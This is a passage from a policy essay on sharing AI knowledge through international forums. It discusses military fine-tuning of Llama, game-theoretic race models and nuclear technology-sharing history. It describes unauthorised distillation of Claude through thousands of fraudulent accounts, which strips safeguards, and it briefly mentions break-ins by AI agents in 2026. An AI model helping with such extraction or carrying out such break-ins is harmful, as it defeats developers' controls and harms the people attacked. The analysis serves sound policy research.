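*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters article from November 2024, describes a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from the main research academy of China's military, the People's Liberation Army. The researchers further trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, on military dialogue to make ChatBIT, a tool meant to gather intelligence and answer questions for commanders. Another paper, from two researchers at a state-owned aircraft maker, described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming electronics from the air.

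Meta's licence forbids military use, and the company called the work "unauthorized", but it had no practical way to stop people who already had the weights. The case is good evidence that a licence does not keep an openly released model from foreign militaries.

ChatBIT is weak evidence that Llama made China's military more powerful. The researchers claimed that it beat some models that were about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but didn't say how they had measured this or whether anyone was using the tool. They had trained it on only 100,000 military dialogue records. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called this "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of words and word fragments used to train large models. She had an obvious interest in playing the case down, but the 100,000 figure came from the researchers.

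The case also doesn't show that the military needed an American model. By June 2025, Chinese military and intelligence agencies seemed to have moved quickly from Western and open-source models to DeepSeek (NZ Herald's *The name is Bot, James Bot*), although Recorded Future (2025), a security company, thought it very likely that the military was using both foreign and Chinese models. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of military procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools in six months. That is a small number for a platform that carries about 25,000 notices a day. Reuters later found Chinese models in research on drone swarms and robot dogs, according to The Decoder's *Reuters*.

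If Meta had kept Llama closed, the military might have waited a year or two for a Chinese model of the same quality. But Llama may have given everyone in China such models sooner. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that many Chinese laboratories first built on Llama and its architecture, though the best soon stopped relying on American models. I think this effect was probably larger than ChatBIT's, but nobody has measured it.

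### Training on a rival's answers

A developer can learn from a closed model too, by asking it a great many questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own large models into small, cheap ones. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, so many may have looked like ordinary customers. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee that month. By July the Trump administration was alleging that Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model in this way. Moonshot denied it and credited its own innovations, and China's government says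 that American firms do the same.

All these accusers have commercial or political reasons to complain, and outsiders can't check the companies' account logs. Better evidence comes from the Chinese researchers' own publications. Aaj News' *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that researchers with military links widely used distillation. One military unit wanted help with sensitive source code but couldn't routinely show it to a foreign company's model. It had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries and ran that model inside military networks. Researchers at a university close to the weapons industry used Claude 3 Haiku to create training data for a system that monitors social media.

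These examples are less alarming than the headline. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model in its family. Some other papers in the review, such as one on shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone, describe an ordinary engineering technique. Distilled models also gain only some of the original model's abilities.

But distillation does weaken the idea that a closed model's capabilities stay contained. Anthropic warned that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards, which is a serious problem if the original had dangerous knowledge and was only trained to refuse to share it. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but that evidently didn't keep these researchers out.

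### How far behind are open-weight models?

The gap between closed and open-weight models roughly indicates how long a dangerous ability stays under someone's control. In October 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months in a report that December. Both estimates are about a year old, and they measure general ability, so the lag for a particular skill such as hacking could be longer or shorter.

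Even an eight-month gap between closed and open-weight models gives defenders little time. Suppose a closed model becomes able to find serious flaws in widely used software. Its developer can give hospitals and banks early access so that they can repair their systems, but they have to finish before an open-weight model can do the same. After that, anyone can download the model, and no company can monitor how they use it or cut off their access. Under these conditions, passing a warning quickly through a forum helps defenders a lot, and any secret it reveals gives a rival little advantage because it would be public within months anyway.

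How much the gap shrinks depends partly on policy. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their code and weights, and that developers have made over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models.

### Are forums the leak?

In every case above, capability crossed the border through a download or a customer account. Forums pass on much less than either.

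| Channel | What it passes on | Who can get it | Can the sender stop it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | A whole working model | Anyone | No |
| Commercial access | A model's answers, which a rival can train on | Customers, including some with false identities | Yes, but not for answers already collected |
| Research papers | Methods | Anyone | No |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Test methods and some joint test results | Ten members, and the public for published guidance | Only for future exchanges |
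| US-China dialogue | Views on risks, with testing practices planned | Two governments | Only for future exchanges |

A Chinese laboratory that wants a stronger model can get more by downloading Llama or questioning Claude than by reading the network's guide to benchmark tests. It also doesn't need a forum to meet American scientists. William Hannas of Georgetown University told Reuters that "there is too much collaboration going on" between the two countries' best researchers to shut China out.

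I wouldn't treat this as proof that forums are safe. We know military researchers use Llama because they publish papers about it, but nobody publishes a paper about a useful remark they heard at a closed meeting. These meetings could also start to cover more sensitive material. An institute that has learned to draw out a model's full hacking ability might teach a foreign colleague the technique in an afternoon, and that kind of tacit knowledge is hard to get from a download.

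A forum can also help spread a dangerous capability by reporting that it is possible. The bird flu experiments were important partly because scientists hadn't known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. If an institute tells a rival government that a model can now design a working cyberattack from scratch, the rival learns that the goal is achievable and worth funding, even if it learns nothing about the method. In AI, this information usually gets out quickly anyway, because companies advertise what their models can do.

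The relevant risk is therefore the extra risk that a forum adds to these other channels. The December 2024 workshop on open-source AI asked researchers to study open models in the same way. The extra risk from a forum looks very small for principles, incident notices and basic test methods, but it would be much larger for elicitation techniques or test sets about weapons.

### Supervised access

The biosecurity board wanted a way to share a finding only with those who needed it. This is easier for AI developers, because they can end a tester's access to a model, whereas a scientist can't unread a recipe for a virus. Shevlane later developed this idea under the name "structured access".

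Developers can give different users different levels of access. The public might get a model that refuses dangerous requests, while a government institute might get the same model with some safeguards off, on a secure system that records every question. A hospital's security team might get help finding flaws in the hospital's own software. The developer's aim is to give defenders a head start over attackers.

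Distillation shows the limits of supervised access. Every answer used to train another model transfers some of the original model's ability, and banned users can return through false accounts. Supervision works better with a few known users than with millions of unknown ones, because the developer can check who they are and notice when one asks for far more than the job requires. But it does nothing about an open-weight model that catches up a few months later.

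In June 2026 the US government imposed supervised access to GPT-5.6. The White House told OpenAI not to release the model to the public yet (Hashim, 2026, *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*). Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview period, and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. Earlier that month the government had blocked Anthropic's Fable model over similar fears about hacking. Hashim welcomed the government's action but criticised it for having no defined standard for when a model is safe to release.

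The limits did affect foreign users. Hashim reports that Anthropic met officials to discuss easing an "export ban on Fable", which implies that Washington had restricted sales abroad. Customers for GPT-5.6 presumably needed approval in every country. The restrictions also affected users who were plainly not adversaries. Legion, a legal technology start-up, sued the government over the bans on Fable and on Mythos, another Anthropic model, and called the harm to its business "existential". Even America's National Security Agency, whose analysts had been testing Mythos, reportedly lost access during the dispute between Anthropic and the White House.

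That last episode should worry foreign governments that rely on American companies for access to the models they test. If a quarrel in Washington can cut off an American intelligence agency, it can also cut off an institute in London or Tokyo. A forum could help by getting governments to agree in advance which foreign testers keep access when a release is on hold.

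## Does sharing slow or speed a race between rivals?

Sharing can change how careful rivals are, even if nobody misuses the shared knowledge. Bostrom fears sharing will take away the time a leader could spend on safety work, while supporters of forums hope it will build enough trust for rivals to stop hurrying.

Economists and political scientists have studied these effects by describing a race in a few equations and working out what each side would do if it looked after its own interests and expected the others to do the same. These formal models are useful for showing which facts the answer depends on, but they aren't evidence about how governments actually behave.

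### How a lead buys safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out a model that several later ones build on. In it, teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works safely equals the winner's safety level. If it doesn't work safely, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

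Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", a number that measures how much it minds losing. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with enmity 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader wants to be as careful as possible without letting the laggard win. The laggard can overtake by dropping its own precautions, but then it will probably cause the disaster itself. The leader can therefore raise its safety level up to the point where overtaking starts to pay for the laggard, which gives a simple formula:

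Leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity (with a maximum of 1)

Chance of disaster = 1 − leader's safety level

For example, if the lead is 0.4 and enmity is 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its safety level to just under 0.1, which gives it an expected payoff of about 0.1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 50 per cent chance of a safe outcome worth 0.2 to it, so its expected payoff is also 0.1. If the leader were any more careful, the laggard would do better by overtaking.

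Now suppose the leader shares capability knowledge and its lead shrinks to 0.1.

| | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sharing | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Sharing cuts only the lead | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| Sharing also cuts enmity | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |

Enmity has to fall to 0.2 just to bring the risk back to its original level. In general, sharing makes this race safer only if it cuts enmity by a larger proportion than it cuts the lead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technologies or discoveries to reduce enmity, but they don't estimate how well it works. A yearly meeting about test methods might improve relations a little while barely reducing the lead, which would make the race safer. Handing over the weights of a frontier model would cut the lead a lot, and enmity is unlikely to fall as much.

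Sharing is much safer when enmity is low. If the lead is 0.4 and enmity is only 0.3, the leader takes full precautions and would still do so after giving away a quarter of its lead.

Armstrong and colleagues don't treat safety knowledge separately, but a small change to their model shows what it might do. Suppose a new method lets a team reach any safety level while losing only half as much speed as usual. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety level doubles from 0.125 to 0.25 if both teams have the method. If only the leader has it, the level rises to about 0.33, because the laggard must drop more of its slower precautions to overtake. The method raises the leader's safety level either way, but by less when it is shared, since even pure safety knowledge can help the laggard go faster and narrow the lead.

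Extra competitors also make the race more dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities. If the teams are completely hostile and their capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is about 42 per cent with two teams and 67 per cent with five, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability when there are more teams. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. These results count against sharing that brings new developers to the front, such as releasing the weights of the strongest models.

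### Telling rivals how far you have got

Knowing how advanced a rival is doesn't directly help anyone build a better system, but it can change the race. Forums produce this information whenever their members test a model together and compare results.

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that sharing information about capabilities can make disaster more likely. With the same two hostile teams, if neither knows any team's capability, even its own, both take full precautions and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent, and if each knows both, it is 42 per cent. A team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or only risk disaster in a race it would have won anyway. Two teams that know they are almost level can see exactly how much a small cut in precautions would improve their chances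 of winning.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, kept most of this set-up but added luck, so the team that is ahead doesn't always win. How often it wins depends on the race's "decisiveness", meaning how much a small advantage raises the chance of victory. If decisiveness is very high, their model gives the same formula as Armstrong's.

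When both luck and capability affect who wins a race, telling two states each other's capabilities can make them more careful or less. They may learn that they are far apart, so the laggard has little to gain from recklessness and the leader can relax. Or they may learn that they are close, and both cut corners. The first effect is stronger when luck matters a lot, so openness is safer in those races than each state knowing only its own capability. The second can be stronger when small advantages are decisive.

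In one of their simulations, of two very hostile states, secrecy is safer than knowing each other's capabilities only when decisiveness is above about 6. Decisiveness determines how much a state improves its chance of winning by cutting corners. At 6, a state that drops a tenth of its precautions against an equal rival raises that chance from 50 to about 65 per cent.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think that races usually become more decisive as they go on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments knew much more about what a bomb required, and the work had become secret and hurried. If AI follows the same path, sharing information about progress becomes riskier as developers get closer to something decisive.

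Two historical examples point in opposite directions. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that build-up. But when the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Americans learned that they had underestimated their rival, and President Eisenhower gave the delayed US satellite project a higher priority.

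The missile example fits the model only loosely, because the two countries were competing to have the most missiles as well as to invent them first. It also shows a problem with voluntary progress reports. Khrushchev was bluffing, so a forum that simply asked him for figures would have made things worse.

### The dangerous laggard

In Armstrong's model, the laggard matters only because the leader fears it. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines laggards that might use a dangerous technology themselves.

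Two states learn about a technology over time, and each can wait or use it now. A state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, which it understands poorly, or a weaker version that it understands better. Using the technology might win the contest, do nothing or cause a disaster for both. Once a state fully masters the technology, using it carries no risk.

A hostile, fairly capable laggard uses its most powerful version of the technology early because it expects to lose otherwise. In one of the paper's examples, each such attempt has an 11 per cent chance of disaster. If the laggard catches up, it can get equal power from a version it understands better, with a 1 per cent chance of disaster. Helping it catch up therefore makes both states safer.

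If the laggard is only moderately hostile, or its technology is too weak to give it a real chance, it holds back from using the technology. Helping it catch up makes things worse, because it then starts using the technology. The effect of sharing capability knowledge therefore depends on who receives it, and the most hostile of the capable laggards may be the safest to help. Few governments would accept that advice, and Stafford and colleagues warn against applying it too broadly. They suggest that reducing enmity, or persuading both sides not to use the technology, may work better than adjusting the gap between them.

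Their other main finding, about safety knowledge, supports RAND's worry about seatbelts and faster driving. When a technology becomes safer, the risk from using it more can outweigh the improvement, an effect known as risk compensation.

In the paper's low-enmity example, neither state uses the technology while one is behind if the most powerful version has a 21 per cent chance of causing a disaster with each use. If shared safety research cuts that risk to 16 per cent, both states use their most powerful version straight away. The chance that the race ends in disaster, calculated from the paper's numbers, then rises from about 4 per cent to about 17 per cent. Even if the research cut the risk per use to 10 per cent, the overall risk would be about 11 per cent.

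Stafford and colleagues are thinking of cases like fully autonomous weapons, which armies have held back from using. They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until those results would reduce the risk substantially, or should work on making a less powerful system safer so that states choose it instead.

Risk compensation, where making a system safer encourages states to use it, is a weaker objection when states already use the dangerous version. Making it safer then reduces the danger without prompting them to adopt it. Very hostile states are more likely to be in this position, so safety knowledge is more likely to help enemies than friends who are still being cautious.

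### Trading knowledge for restraint

The sharing discussed so far is unconditional, but a leader could require something in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether the leader could share some discoveries if the laggard gives up a dangerous line of work. They take the idea from the nuclear bargain, in which countries that renounced nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides some of that help and checks that the countries keep their promise.

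In this model, two states can pay for research in each period. Research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Every discovery has everyday benefits, and any discovery might also be transformative AI, which gives the first state to reach it a lasting advantage and ends the race.

Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the race resumes permanently. The leader gains because it is certain to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gets a steady supply of technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one state is experimenting and it shares only designs it has already tested.

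Whether both sides accept the deal depends on the size of the gap between them. If the everyday benefits of AI are small enough, any gap above a certain size prevents a race, because a distant laggard either takes the deal or gives up on its own. If the benefits are larger, even a distant laggard would keep researching, and the deal may work only when the gap lies between a lower and an upper limit. A laggard that is too close would rather try to overtake the leader, while a leader that is too far ahead has little to fear and would rather keep its discoveries.

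In Stafford and Trager's model, this middle range exists if discoveries come often enough, their everyday benefits are neither too small nor too large, each one has a low enough chance of being the breakthrough, and coming first matters enough. In their numerical example, both sides accept the deal only when the gap is two discoveries. At one the laggard refuses, and at three or more the leader refuses. If the everyday benefits are too large, the two sides don't agree at any gap.

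High stakes can help rivals reach a deal, because the leader will give something up to avoid a race only if it fears losing. When Stafford and Trager made losing the race less harmful in this example, the laggard became willing to accept the deal whatever the gap between them, but the leader was no longer willing to offer it.

Sharing capability knowledge before negotiating could prevent a later deal, because the laggard might get close enough to prefer racing. Cutting the laggard off completely could also prevent one, by making the leader feel too secure to offer anything.

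Sharing can work where payments fail. If the leader pays the laggard not to do research, the gap keeps growing until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader stops paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it may refuse the deal. A single large payment doesn't help either, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Regular sharing keeps the laggard close enough to restart the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. But Stafford and Trager also found cases where only payments work.

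They also tested whether the deal survives cheating. It sometimes does when the laggard can do research in secret, for example if the breakthrough is probably a long way off or accidents are very damaging. It can also work when the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries and expects one older discovery on a fixed schedule. This version is fragile because if a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing new to share, the laggard can't distinguish that from a broken promise.

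The model comes from a preliminary working paper, covers only two states, and treats knowledge as countable units that build on one another. Real research doesn't come in such units, so Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date or disclose agreed milestones on a schedule. They don't model how carefully the leader works once its rival has stopped, though they expect the leader to feel less pressure to cut corners.

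### Offers to share the benefits of AI

Several proposals for AI agreements include a trade of this kind. In 2024 the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", under which member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems with other countries and use tools like export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists benefit sharing and scientific collaboration as possible parts of an agreement.

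The benefits could include money, computing power, access to AI models and training for engineers. Stafford and Trager's model suggests that it matters which of these is offered. Access to an AI model over the internet is useful, but the supplier can end it at any time, and it doesn't teach the recipient how to build one. That makes it closer to a payment than to shared knowledge, and the recipient might worry that the supplier will cut off access once it is safely ahead. The US government's blocks on new American models in June 2026 would make that worry understandable.

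Regular transfers of older model weights are closer to the deal in the theoretical model. If the leader handed over its two-year-old model each year, the laggard would stay a constant distance behind. The laggard could also keep the models it had received if the deal collapsed, which would make the promise more believable. But the leader would lose control of every model it sent, risking theft and misuse.

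In the model, a leader has a reason to share with a country that might overtake it, but most countries have far too little computing power to do that. A purely self-interested leader would offer them very little. Proposals to share AI's benefits with poorer countries therefore need another justification, such as fairness or the wish to have more countries enforce the rules.

Nobody has shown how to separate permitted work from forbidden work. A state that received general AI models and training could use much of that help to work toward the breakthrough it had promised not to pursue. Checking compliance would also be difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers states that might spend billions of dollars on secret projects and on defeating inspections.

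### Slowing down together

Rivals could also agree to all slow down. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for this in September 2026, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published that month, models such an agreement.

Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a pause to full speed, and can change speed at any time. Safety work advances steadily, but more slowly than AI development at full speed. There is no danger as long as safety work can handle the strongest model. Once that model becomes too strong, the firms share a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

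Suppose full-speed development by both firms would raise their profits by 20 per cent a year, but safety work can keep up with only half that speed. Racing past that limit would then add 10 percentage points of growth a year. If it also brought a constant risk of disaster above about 10 per cent a year, both firms would be better off staying within the limit together. If shared research let safety work keep up with three quarters of full speed, racing would add only 5 points, so a risk above about 5 per cent a year would make restraint the better choice.

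Safety knowledge therefore encourages caution here, whereas it encouraged recklessness in the risk compensation example. Faster safety work lets Fudenberg and Koh's firms make progress without danger, so they have less to gain by crossing the line. In the earlier example, a small improvement to a weapon that is still dangerous gives a state more reason to use it.

Even when restraint is better for both firms, each has to believe the other will keep to it. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, and only restraint when it is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. A forum could probably help most in this middle range, because regular contact can change expectations.

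Information about progress also helps in this model. A firm that can hide its newest systems until release can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it is more tempted to cheat. In Armstrong's model, each team chooses once and can't respond to the others, so it mainly uses information to judge how much safety it has to give up. When rivals can respond, they can use information to catch cheats. Stafford and Trager make the same point, and add that developers can't calculate how much corner-cutting would win the race because they don't yet know the exact steps to transformative AI.

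*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased systems are. Sharing this information would lay the groundwork for inspections and help each side judge whether the other was close to something catastrophic.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about warnings, arguing that a disaster that hits everyone equally doesn't affect either side's decision, however large it is. Roughly, if a rival will deploy the dangerous system anyway, waiting doesn't protect anyone. If this is right, a forum that convinced both sides that advanced AI could kill millions wouldn't slow them down unless each also had reason to expect the other to wait.

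*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that a pause between two countries lasts only while each has time to respond if the other secretly advances. Evenly matched countries have less time, so sharing capability knowledge could make a pause harder to keep by narrowing the gap between them, even when it calms a country desperate to catch up. Cheaper monitoring, faster responses and verified safety commitments all help a pause last.

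### Where the models disagree

| Model | Sharing safety knowledge | Sharing capability knowledge | Sharing information about progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Not modelled separately; cheaper precautions would help | More dangerous unless enmity falls by a larger proportion than the lead | Often more dangerous, especially between hostile rivals |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Not modelled | More dangerous if it brings rivals close together in a decisive race | Safer when luck matters a lot, but can be more dangerous when small advantages decide |
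| Stafford and colleagues | Can backfire if it tempts states to use something they were avoiding | Safer if the laggard is hostile and capable, otherwise more dangerous | Not modelled; both sides know |
| Stafford and Trager | Tested designs save the laggard from repeating accidents | Can prevent a race if the laggard gives up the dangerous work and the gap is right | Makes the deal easier to enforce, but isn't always necessary |
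| Fudenberg and Koh | Faster safety work makes restraint easier | Not modelled | Makes restraint easier |
| *Agreements Have a Clock* | Verified safety commitments help a pause last | Can shorten a pause by making rivals more equal | Monitoring helps a pause last |

Disagreements about sharing capability knowledge come largely from different assumptions about the laggard. A wide gap is good if the laggard can only frighten the leader, but if the laggard can cause a disaster by itself, a wide gap may make it reckless.

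The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 show that more than one developer can cause an accident, and can do so without winning the race first. Armstrong's assumption that only the winner's safety matters therefore looks doubtful for accidents of this size, though it could still hold for a single decisive breakthrough.

In a version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model where the loser's precautions also count, each state took fewer precautions because it bore the full burden of its own but got only part of the benefit. The same free-rider problem discourages laboratories from paying for safety research, and it makes sharing methods that reduce the burden of precautions more useful. Risk compensation is less of a worry for these agents than for a weapon that armies still avoid, because the companies are already running the agents.

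## What happened when states shared nuclear technology and nuclear safety methods?

The history of nuclear technology is better evidence than mathematical models of how governments behave when they share dangerous knowledge, because states have been sharing it for more than seventy years, sometimes with enemies. They have shared civil technology, such as reactors, fuel and training, which resembles capability knowledge in AI because it can also help a country build a weapon. They have also shared a few methods for preventing accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosions, which resemble AI safety knowledge.

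### The Atoms for Peace bargain

After the Second World War the United States kept nearly all its nuclear technology secret, even from Britain. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 anyway, and Britain followed in 1952. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed, in a UN speech that became known as "Atoms for Peace", that countries with nuclear technology help others use it for electricity, medicine and farming. The United States then trained foreign scientists and supplied many countries with research reactors, which are small reactors used for experiments and making medical materials.

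Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverted it to military ones. Under its inspection system, called safeguards, a state tells the agency how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors compare these records with their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras. They look for missing material, especially enough to make a bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

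At first, safeguards usually covered only the equipment that a supplier had provided. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required members without nuclear weapons never to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty affirmed their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament.

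Suppliers also set their own conditions. American law requires every civil nuclear agreement to include IAEA safeguards and physical protection for nuclear material, as New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy* explains. The recipient also needs American consent to enrich or reprocess the material it receives. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both have civil uses but can also produce material for the core of a bomb.

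Supplier countries found it hard to keep uranium enrichment and reprocessing technology out of nuclear trade. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the main suppliers to stop selling it to states that didn't already have it, but they couldn't agree, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). The Obama administration then asked individual countries to promise not to enrich or reprocess. The United Arab Emirates agreed in 2009 and has since built a large nuclear power station.

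Many people credit this bargain with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states in single digits. But contributors to H-Diplo/ISSF (2015), an online forum for historians and political scientists, point out that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to stop other countries getting the bomb, and not for noble reasons. Some of the restraint credited to the bargain may therefore have come from pressure by the two superpowers. This matters for any AI agreement modelled on the treaty, such as the exchanges of knowledge for restraint that Stafford and Trager analysed, because today's rivals might not apply the same pressure together.

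### Did civil aid help countries build bombs?

The strongest evidence that sharing civil nuclear technology helped spread nuclear weapons comes from *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009), which analysed more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, made weapons more likely.

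His explanation is that aid makes a bomb cheaper to build, so a frightened government finds it easier to decide to build one. A country may accept a reactor with no intention of making weapons, then use the same scientists and equipment to build a bomb after a crisis with its neighbour ten years later. If he is right, a supplier can't rely on the recipient's good intentions at the time of the deal.

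India is the best-known example. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a civilian reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, but the deal included no international inspections. The United States supplied Iran with a research reactor, enriched uranium and shielded rooms for handling radioactive material while the two countries were allies. Between 1988 and 1992, after they had become enemies, Iran secretly extracted plutonium from fuel pellets it had irradiated in that reactor. Fuhrmann adds in *Iran's Nuclear Program* that North Korean scientists trained in the Soviet Union and South African scientists trained in the United States later contributed to their countries' bombs.

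Matthew Kroenig also linked the spread of weapons to transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology and bomb designs. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries were more likely to pursue weapons if the IAEA had given them technical help with producing or reprocessing nuclear fuel. This result is uncomfortable for supporters of an international AI agency, because the IAEA was spreading the skills while also checking for misuse.

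These statistics can't fully separate cause from effect. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civil nuclear help, so an interest in weapons may have led to some of the agreements. Suppliers also choose whom to help. Fuhrmann argues that they mostly offer aid to gain political cooperation, as when the United States used it to strengthen its alliance with Iran and influence oil prices. The countries they court may often be in dangerous regions, where they would want weapons with or without the aid.

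### Why so few power stations led to weapons

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, studied power reactors instead of cooperation agreements and reached a more reassuring conclusion. He counted 28 countries that built, inherited or began building power reactors and never pursued nuclear weapons. Only five countries started a nuclear energy programme before a weapons programme (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan). Of those, only Argentina had a working power reactor when its weapons programme began, and scholars dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb.

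Miller then compared the yearly chance of starting a weapons programme between 1954 and 2000. The number of programmes in the table is calculated from his percentages.

| Country's situation in a given year | Years observed, all countries together | Weapons programmes started | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
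| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

The last two rows seem to support Fuhrmann, because the chance more than doubles when a country is building or running a reactor. But rich industrial countries are more likely to build reactors and also more able to build bombs. After allowing for industry and wealth, Miller found that a nuclear energy programme raised the odds of pursuing weapons by about 40 per cent, too small an effect to tell apart from chance. A strong industrial base multiplied the odds by about seven. In most of his other calculations, energy programmes were linked to slightly lower odds.

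The data include only fifteen weapons programmes, so a single country can change the result. Miller admits that such small numbers make a real effect hard to detect. His work is good evidence that power reactors don't have a large effect, but weaker evidence that they have none.

His explanation is that energy programmes make building a bomb technically easier but politically harder, partly because they attract attention. Foreign companies visit the sites and intelligence agencies know where to look. In declassified American assessments, analysts underestimated a country's weapons programme about 15 per cent of the time when it had an energy programme and about 52 per cent of the time when it didn't. Countries with energy programmes were also more than three times as likely to face American sanctions in any year of their weapons work. The declassified files may not be a fair sample, but some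 well-known cases fit his explanation. North Korea, which had no energy programme, had probably already made enough plutonium for one or two bombs by the time the United States could organise international action in 1992.

The other reason is that energy programmes make countries dependent on foreign suppliers. Most reactors run on enriched uranium, which few countries make. Taiwan had a weapons programme in the 1970s but relied on American fuel for its new power stations. At a 1977 meeting, most of the Taiwanese officials present said they had to accept American demands because they expected nuclear power to provide half the island's electricity. Sweden had designed its energy programme partly to produce plutonium for weapons, but it came to depend on American technology, which gave the United States a way to discourage it from building a bomb.

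This restraint worked only when a supplier was willing to use its power. France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all acquired nuclear weapons while they had energy programmes. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them because it had other priorities.

Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, because they measured different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Those countries could still have gained trained scientists and research equipment, without the visible sites and the need for foreign fuel that restrained Taiwan. Miller himself thinks it is almost obvious that nuclear know-how helps a country build weapons. Together, their findings suggest that sharing is riskier when the recipient can keep using what it learned after relations break down.

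### Sharing a lock with an enemy

The United States developed safety devices for nuclear weapons, including the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from using a weapon without the right code, and sensors that detect whether a weapon is following its normal flight path or has, for example, fallen off a truck. Since an accidental explosion in one country could start a war that harms others, the United States seems to have an obvious reason to share such devices. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, said that "anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this", and gave Iran as an example.

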